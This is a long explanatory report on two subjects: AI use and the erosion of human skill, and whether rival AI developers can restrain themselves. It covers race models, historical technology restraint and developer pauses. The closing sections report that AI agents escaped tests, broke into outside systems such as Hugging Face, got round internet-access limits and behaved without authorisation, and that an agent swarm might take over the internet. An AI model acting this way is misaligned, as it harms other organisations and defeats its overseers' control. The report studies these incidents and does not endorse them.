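A change in the mix of patients is an obvious possible explanation for the drop. In Norwegian data from 2021 to 2025, doctors found larger growths in 56% of patients who came for follow-up checks and in 30% of those who came with symptoms. If the Polish centres had a similar gap, the share of follow-up patients would have to fall by more than 20 percentage points to produce the whole drop. That would be a big change in a few months, and the drop remained after a statistical adjustment for other factors.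 But researchers can adjust only for factors that were recorded. The AI is a plausible explanation, but one study of this kind isn't enough to establish it.

The Norwegian data come from a newer study that found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

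| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once they stopped using it, neither group's results differed significantly from its results at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, so they may have got used to waiting for it to mark something. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit might have worn off.

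This study is also inconclusive. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Even for the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

A hospital might accept some loss of skill in return for better results overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off. The hospital would then find more growths if it used AI in more than 43% of examinations. Its patients would mainly need to worry if the AI failed or if they went to a clinic without it.

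### Accepting wrong answers

People can also do badly while they are still using the AI, if it gives a wrong answer and they believe it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

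Some people worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot, which they did on more than half the puzzles. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 31% with the faulty chatbot, which implies about 46% for people working alone and 71% with the accurate one.

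Using the chatbot made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they were doing didn't remove the effect, and neither did a time limit. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, while those who enjoyed hard thinking or scored higher on reasoning tests were less likely to. According to Metodo Viral's *Cognitive surrender in decision-making*, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning about 73% of the time and rejected it about 20% of the time.

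Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but following the chatbot may have been reasonable. If a correct chatbot adds 25 points and a wrong one subtracts 15, people benefit on average whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time. If it is right nine times out of ten, they gain an average of 21 points. Participants had no warning that the chatbot in the experiment was unreliable, and ordinary chatbots rarely fail on such puzzles.

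The experiment casts doubt on people's ability to notice when an AI is wrong. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes seconds, so checking was about as easy as it ever gets, yet people accepted most of the wrong answers. A professional reviewer whose job is to look for errors should do better, but she would also face errors that are harder to spot.

Surveys suggest something similar happens at work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, and people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more. But the survey relied on people's own impressions of how hard they had thought, and they may have trusted the AI most on tasks that needed little thought.

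### Asking a chatbot what to do with one's life

Many of the questions people bring to chatbots, unlike puzzles, have no right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which the AI might leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and instructions on when to send them.

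Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. A much smaller number of conversations showed signs of actual harm. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

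The true rate of harm could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. It could also be lower than the 8% suggests, since asking for advice about a relationship is normal and often sensible. Three of the four authors have links to organisations that study or build AI, and two work at Anthropic, whose model both held the conversations and classified them. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same people gradually stopped making up their own minds.

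Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power over one's life only when a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver hasn't lost power in this sense, because she can still get where she wants to go.

### What makes the difference

The clearest evidence about what makes AI use harmful comes from the Turkish school, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. Among the adults and programmers, people who asked for explanations also did better than people who asked for answers, but they had chosen how to use the AI. All this fits the idea that people learn the parts of a task they do themselves, as does the improvement among customer-support staff, who still chose what to send.

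By that standard, plenty of AI use is harmless. A programmer who will never use Trio again loses nothing by letting the AI write the code. But someone who will supervise an AI that writes Trio code every day needs to learn how that code fails, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst on questions about this.

People don't necessarily learn to tell the difference by themselves. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits, found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made them more responsible users. It suggests a cycle in which students delegate more, get worse at the work and then need to delegate even more, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis by following a group of students over time.

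None of these experiments followed people over years of AI use. A randomised trial that long would be difficult because few people would agree to avoid AI for years, and many would cheat. In longer studies, such as those of doctors and tutoring records, it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same period.

The experiments also used chatbots or simple aids, not agents that work for hours unattended. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, since a programmer wouldn't have to write questions or copy the code. That seems likely for the skill the agent takes over. But an agent might give her time to learn design or management, which a quiz about Trio wouldn't measure. A better test would be to give some programmers agents for six months, then ask all the programmers, including those without agents, to find faults in an unfamiliar program without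 help.

### Whether preserving skill pays

Companies that sell AI have some reason to avoid designs that make people think. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with AI used it mainly to get answers. If a chatbot offered only hints and half of those people moved to a rival, it would lose about a third of its active users. Students who have paid for a course might be more patient with hints than the participants, who were paid a few dollars to solve fraction problems. A hint-giving tutor can also cost more to make, since GPT Tutor needed input from teachers.

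Users' ratings could push developers the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where there was a moderate or severe risk of Claude taking over their judgment. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trains its model on such ratings will therefore learn about harm that users notice, but may get higher ratings for harm that goes unnoticed. Still, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which responses people prefer, it didn't clearly favour or discourage the risky responses.

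A company can make the safer design optional and lose few customers. Shen and Tamkin point out that ChatGPT has a study mode and Claude Code has modes that explain its work. These modes help only people who turn them on, and a tired student with homework due at midnight probably won't.

Schools and employers have a better reason to pay for skill than someone who just wants to finish a task. A school can buy an AI tutor because its students will take the exam without AI. Students using GPT Tutor did even better in practice than those using ordinary ChatGPT, so such a product needn't feel useless. Employers have less reason than schools. A firm needs people who can check its agents' work, but it has to pay for the slower training, and a programmer who has learned to debug without AI can take that skill to a competitor.

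## Whether competing developers can hold back

An AI developer that spends an extra year testing a model pays for the whole delay. During that year a rival can take its customers, and the testing protects nobody if the rival's model causes a disaster. So a developer can sincerely fear a technology and still build it, because it also fears coming second or expects somebody less careful to build it instead. Every developer might want the whole industry to slow down but be afraid to slow down first.

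### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
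4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A high μ means that skill and resources decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

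If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But its AI is also more likely to fail if it wins, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they never start.

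Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
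| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. Extra teams can make it safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. The surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate, and if everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind.

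Several assumptions behind the idea of an AI race are doubtful, including that it has a finishing line and that whoever crosses it first gets everything worth having. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI development may have no end, and that in many industries late entrants do better by copying the pioneer. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) adds that other developers might copy, steal or independently rediscover an AI's capabilities, in which case no developer would keep the advantage for long.

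The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, though some customers will pay more for a product that reliably does what they ask. Its teams know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, which no real developer does. Each team chooses only once, so it can't respond when a rival speeds up. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding less precise information and a race that unfolds over time.

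Enmity is also easy to mistake for dislike of rivals. Its scale runs from disaster to success, so a team that fears disaster far more than defeat has low enmity even if it detests its rivals. Enmity therefore depends heavily on how bad the developers think a disaster would be.

### Two companies and the size of the disaster

Suppose two companies can each race or hold back. If they do the same thing, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and its rival earns 20. The chance of disaster is 5% if neither races, 20% if one does and 25% if both do. A disaster costs each company D, whichever of them caused it. The table shows each company's earnings minus the expected cost of a disaster. With D = 100, a lone racer expects 80 − 0.20 × 100 = 60.

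| D | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 60 | 0 | 25 |
| 400 | 30 | 0 | −60 | −50 |
| 800 | 10 | −80 | −140 | −150 |

When D is 100, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 45 if the rival holds back, and 25 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both held back.

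When D is 400, a company does better to hold back if its rival holds back (30 against 0) and to race if its rival races (−50 against −60). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if and only if it expects the other to.

When D is 800, a company whose rival races gets −140 by holding back and −150 by racing, so it should hold back even if it doesn't like or trust the rival.

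Holding back always costs a company 30 in earnings. It lowers the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points if the rival also holds back, which makes up for the lost earnings once D, the company's loss from a disaster, reaches 200. If the rival races, holding back lowers the chance by only 5 points, so D has to reach 600.

People who say that developers need a way to check on each other usually have the assurance game in mind. If D is 100, inspections alone are useless, because a company that saw its rival holding back would race. There would also have to be a penalty of more than 15 for racing alone. If D is 400, a company only needs enough confidence that its rival will hold back. Holding back is the better choice when the rival's chance of holding back is greater than 300/D − 0.5. This threshold is 70% when D is 250 and 25% when D is 400, so companies that fear a disaster more need less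 trust in their rivals.

But each company acts on the risks it believes in. Suppose D is 800 and one company thinks every chance of disaster is a tenth of the stated figure. For that company, the threshold rises from 200 to 2,000, so it races. Its more worried rival still holds back, but the rival's expected payoff, by its own estimate, falls from 10 to −140. One optimistic company is enough to break the arrangement, and a company that makes money by racing has a motive to be optimistic. Evidence of danger that both companies accept could therefore help more than a promise to hold back.

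Limited liability makes the problem worse. Suppose a disaster would leave each company owing 800 in damages, but each is worth only 100. It would go bankrupt after losing 100, and its shareholders would owe nothing more. The D it feels is 100, so the companies are back in the prisoner's dilemma, though the true D would have made both hold back. Like the firm that drops its reviewer because bankruptcy caps its losses, each company ignores harm that it could never pay for. (An executive who thinks the disaster might kill her children feels a D that no bankruptcy court can reduce, but she may not have the final say.)

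### When rivals can respond

Real companies can change speed when they see what a rival is doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), prompted by Dario Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier", models two firms that can do this. In the model, knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms could develop AI at top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. After that, a disaster could happen at any time and end both firms' profits for good. A firm that races develops at top speed, while one that paces itself stays level with safety knowledge.

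To illustrate their main result with invented numbers, suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's profit by 30% and cuts its rival's by 25%. Safety advances at 60% of top speed, and the risk is the same however far ahead of safety the firms get. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up 40% of a year's progress. A full year's progress by both would have raised each firm's profit by a net 5%, so each loses 40% of that, or 2% a year. A firm that slows down alone loses 40% of 30%, or 12%.

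- If the risk of disaster is below 2% a year, both firms race and neither wants an agreement to slow down.
- Between 2% and 12%, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves, and what the firms do depends on what they expect of each other.
- Above 12%, pacing is stable but permanent racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival won't.

Firms facing a 1% yearly risk would be right to race only from their own point of view, since Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also felt some of society's losses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar feature. Two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Being unsafe is therefore better for both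 unless the risk exceeds about 13%. Below that level, the companies would gain nothing from agreeing to hold back, even if the risk to the public were serious.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm whose new models stay hidden until release can race and build a lead before its rival reacts. With the same 3% yearly risk and 10% discount rate, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing holds only if models stay hidden for less than about 17 months. They suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased work.

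Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress. But in their model each team chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close behind just tempts a team to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other can also threaten to race if a rival does, and the threat works only if they would notice the rival racing. AI companies clearly can respond to each other, so openness between them probably does more good than harm. A final sprint might be an exception if it ends before anyone can react.

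### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI at the time, listed five conditions that make a company more willing to hold back:

- *High trust*: it is more confident that the others will hold back too.
- *Shared upside*: it gains more if everyone holds back.
- *Low exposure*: it loses less if it holds back and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: it gains less by racing while the others hold back.
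- *Shared downside*: it loses more if everyone races.

Small changes to the payoffs can turn one game into another. In the two-company example with D at 100, suppose customers distrusted a company that raced alone, so that it earned 60 instead of 80. Racing alone would then be worth 40, less than the 45 from holding back together. The prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, in which trust matters because each company would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

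To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues recommended correcting false beliefs about the risks, doing some safety research jointly, opening AI development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. They thought the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though they gain a great deal by being first, is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers. All three pressures were weaker for AI in 2019, partly because buyers couldn't judge how safe a system was.

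Industries sometimes police themselves. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and the chemical industry has a program called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear program is generally considered the more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and punish offenders. AI companies copying it would have to comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

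Repeated dealings also help, because a company that expects to compete with the same rivals for years has a reputation to protect and can retaliate if they cheat. But Askell and colleagues concede that they treated restraint as a yes-or-no choice, whereas companies invest in safety to different degrees and may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken a vague promise. They also thought cooperation would be harder if the leading companies were close together.

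### More than two players

In September 2026, when several AI companies' leaders said they favoured slowing down, the cybersecurity executive Pankit Desai told Rediff that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead". Many people find this argument decisive. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, add to the number of developers who would have to hold back. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten will is about 35%.

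Each company's restraint also does less good when it has many competitors. In the two-company example, holding back against a racing rival cuts the chance of disaster by five percentage points. If many others were racing and holding back cut the chance by only one point, D would have to be 3,000 instead of 600 before holding back was the better choice whatever the others did.

Catalini and colleagues model the rivalry between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country always loses by slowing down alone. They include no term for disaster, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control is a future one. Governments may well think this way, but the formula therefore omits the one thing that could make racing unattractive.

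In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, which a state may consider worse than submission to its rival. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause of their own accord. If they fear it somewhat less, they play an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. In another case, the leader pauses while the weaker state races because it sees its one chance to overtake. States also pause more readily when they are unsure what it would take to win.

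Roussel and colleagues admit that the conditions for a joint pause look limited now, though they think fear of AI is spreading and will improve them. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause. The group defends using only two players by arguing that few countries have the necessary computers and talent.

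*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, partly because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. Desai assumes China's speed is fixed, but it may depend on what American companies do.

Because AI is easy to copy, a country that wins the race may keep its lead only briefly. This makes winning less attractive, but it also means a pause has to include more developers if many of them can catch up. Developers that are far behind needn't join at the start. If the leaders are a year ahead, they can stop for most of a year before anyone overtakes them, and perhaps for longer if the followers make progress mainly by copying them. Having many small developers therefore limits how long the leaders can hold back more than it limits whether they can hold back at all.

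### Gene splicing, cloning and edited babies

The models do not show how people behave when a real technology tempts them. Biologists have had to decide several times whether to hold back. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other prominent biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different species. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules requiring stronger containment for riskier experiments.

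The pause lasted about seven months. Scientists enforced it on one another, and from 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. The agency relaxed them within a few years as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared. The profit motive was weak during the pause, since Genentech, which turned the technique into a business, opened only in 1976. Asilomar shows that a small profession with one main funder can accept a short delay, but AI companies would have to give up revenue they already depend on.

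Human cloning has stayed off the market for much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning babies. The United States has no federal ban, although some states have their own. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. But the bans have been easy to keep, because few people wanted a cloned baby badly enough to pay for one and the method worked very poorly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and researchers didn't announce monkeys cloned in the same way until 2018.

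Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit, is a better test. Many parents would pay to spare their children a disease, although they can often do so by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until its safety was better understood. Less than three years later, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited.

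Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to try the technique. Apparently nobody has repeated what he did, but American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so the profit motive may be getting stronger. He broke the norm alone, but he could harm only a few children. A norm that fails once in three years would be far too weak if a single AI system could endanger everyone.

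### Surveys of technologies left alone

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for other cases. Its AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses the three cases that it has investigated, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates what people gave up:

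| Technology | Value given up | Who enforced restraint | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | Since 1974, though the taboo on research broke in 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, legislators and safety regulators | Since 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany |
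| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics committees | Since 1974, with occasional trials allowed |

These enormous sums mostly measure social need, and the profit motive was much weaker. If somebody cooled the planet, nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Nuclear power would have saved utilities some money, but much of its value was cleaner air. It isn't clear that a vaccine maker would have earned more by finishing a month sooner. AI Impacts calls this weak profit motive its biggest reason for doubting that the cases show real resistance to temptation. AI developers already have paying customers, so their temptation is much stronger.

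The cases are more useful for showing how restraint works. Regulators and ethics committees get the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well, so they lean heavily towards refusal. Small scientific communities can keep a subject off limits, though one respected dissenter may be enough to end the taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on using a technology also slow its development. American safety rules raised the cost of building a nuclear plant about tenfold, so companies built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply.

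AI Impacts expects norms to constrain AI too, but less reliably. Many people have already staked their careers on AI, so it is too late to make the subject taboo. Dangerous AI projects may also be harder to identify than a half-built reactor, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look like one updating a search engine.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, collected far more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American defence research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

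The motives for restraint in Maas's cases vary widely. Some governments feared the risks or wanted to honour a treaty, but others thought the technology was too expensive or wouldn't work. England did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks restraint was easier when a project would take a long time to pay off, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI.

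### What such lists leave out

A list of technologies that people chose to leave alone can't show how often they make that choice. Maas says his longlist contains about 160 candidates, many of which still need checking. The list would look the same whether people had been tempted to pursue 200 technologies or 20,000. AI Impacts has the same problem because it searched for cases of restraint.

The lists may also include technologies that would have failed anyway. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car after 1900 partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. If petrol cars would have replaced electric ones anyway because they performed better, restraint did not cause the decline. Restraint that looks permanent may also turn out to be a delay, as it did with the electric car.

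People also err in the other direction, because they remember the weapons that countries built, while plans that a committee quietly dropped get little or no mention. Maas thinks this makes people underestimate restraint, and that some refusals are now mistaken for sensible judgments that a technology would never have worked. He is probably right that many cases are missing, but nobody can tell how many.

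A fairer test would start with a list of tempting technologies, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many of them were built. The history of nuclear weapons comes closest to such a test. Maas reports that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. That is impressive restraint for such a powerful weapon, but the two countries that led the race, the United States and the Soviet Union, both built the bomb. Many of the countries that gave up did so under pressure from one of these two or under its protection. For a leading AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a superpower that can apply such pressure or offer such protection is probably its own government.

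## What AI developers have held back, and what they have not

Since 2019, AI companies have delayed models, refused customers and stopped training runs, but they have also dropped promises to do such things. In the early cases, they mostly gave up things they weren't yet selling.

### From GPT-2 to the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in plausible prose, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released bigger versions in stages, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell. The delay may not have achieved much, because two graduate students had published a copy of similar size in August.

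Some companies gave up sales in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred the police from using its system for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law governed the technology. But face recognition was a tiny business for these large companies, and specialists such as Clearview AI kept selling to the police.

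Google gave up much more, probably without realising it, by keeping two fluent chatbots from the public. It built Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, but held them back partly because false or offensive answers could have damaged its reputation. Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic also held back its first Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI then released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 Google and Anthropic had both opened chatbots to outside users. Nobody had solved the problem of false answers in the meantime, so the two companies presumably changed their minds because of the competition.

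That same March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI that year. No leading developer stopped. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on how models behave, but developers could have used the six months for work that needs no dangerous model, such as protecting their computers from thieves, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for a delay in 2026.

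### Promises that depended on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. A new clause allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause suits a company that wants to hold back only if the others do, as in an assurance game. But if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their standards.

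In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei later said that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the new policy may never require a pause. Anthropic also pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of the company's promises, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival will always refuse.

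In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which he thought current models were too unreliable to control. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its sales to military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that it said contained similar limits.

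Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued. The public seemed to like the refusal, at least briefly, and on 28 February Claude reached the top of the free chart in Apple's American app store. The dispute shows that a developer can turn down a powerful buyer of operational autonomy. (Google had gone the other way in February 2025, when it deleted a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.)

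### Pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

Anthropic may have given up more by delaying Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, than by any other act of restraint. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Only Anthropic knows how large that lead was. The restraint was partial, since selected organisations could use a preview from April and an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced it. Still, the general public had to wait four months to buy a finished product, which is a long delay.

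In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists several objections, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself.

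The letter's signers weren't necessarily asking anyone to slow down from their current speed. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most of them wanted AI progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents wanted, and hoped only to prevent far faster progress. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the car.

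After agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, developers did start stopping things:

| Company | What it stopped | When | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to release | Two weeks in August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same break-in |
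| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | Breaches of outside organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September | An agent that got round limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests |
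| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | November to January, at least | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The August pauses probably set OpenAI back little, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September pause seems to have hurt it more. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press, and it later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

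OpenAI gave up a product that was weeks from release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. But OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, and few customers would want to answer in court for what it did on their behalf.

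Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes were a good first step, but he thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". If a developer stops after each accident and then resumes, its rivals have no schedule to plan around.

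### Nine hours in September

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

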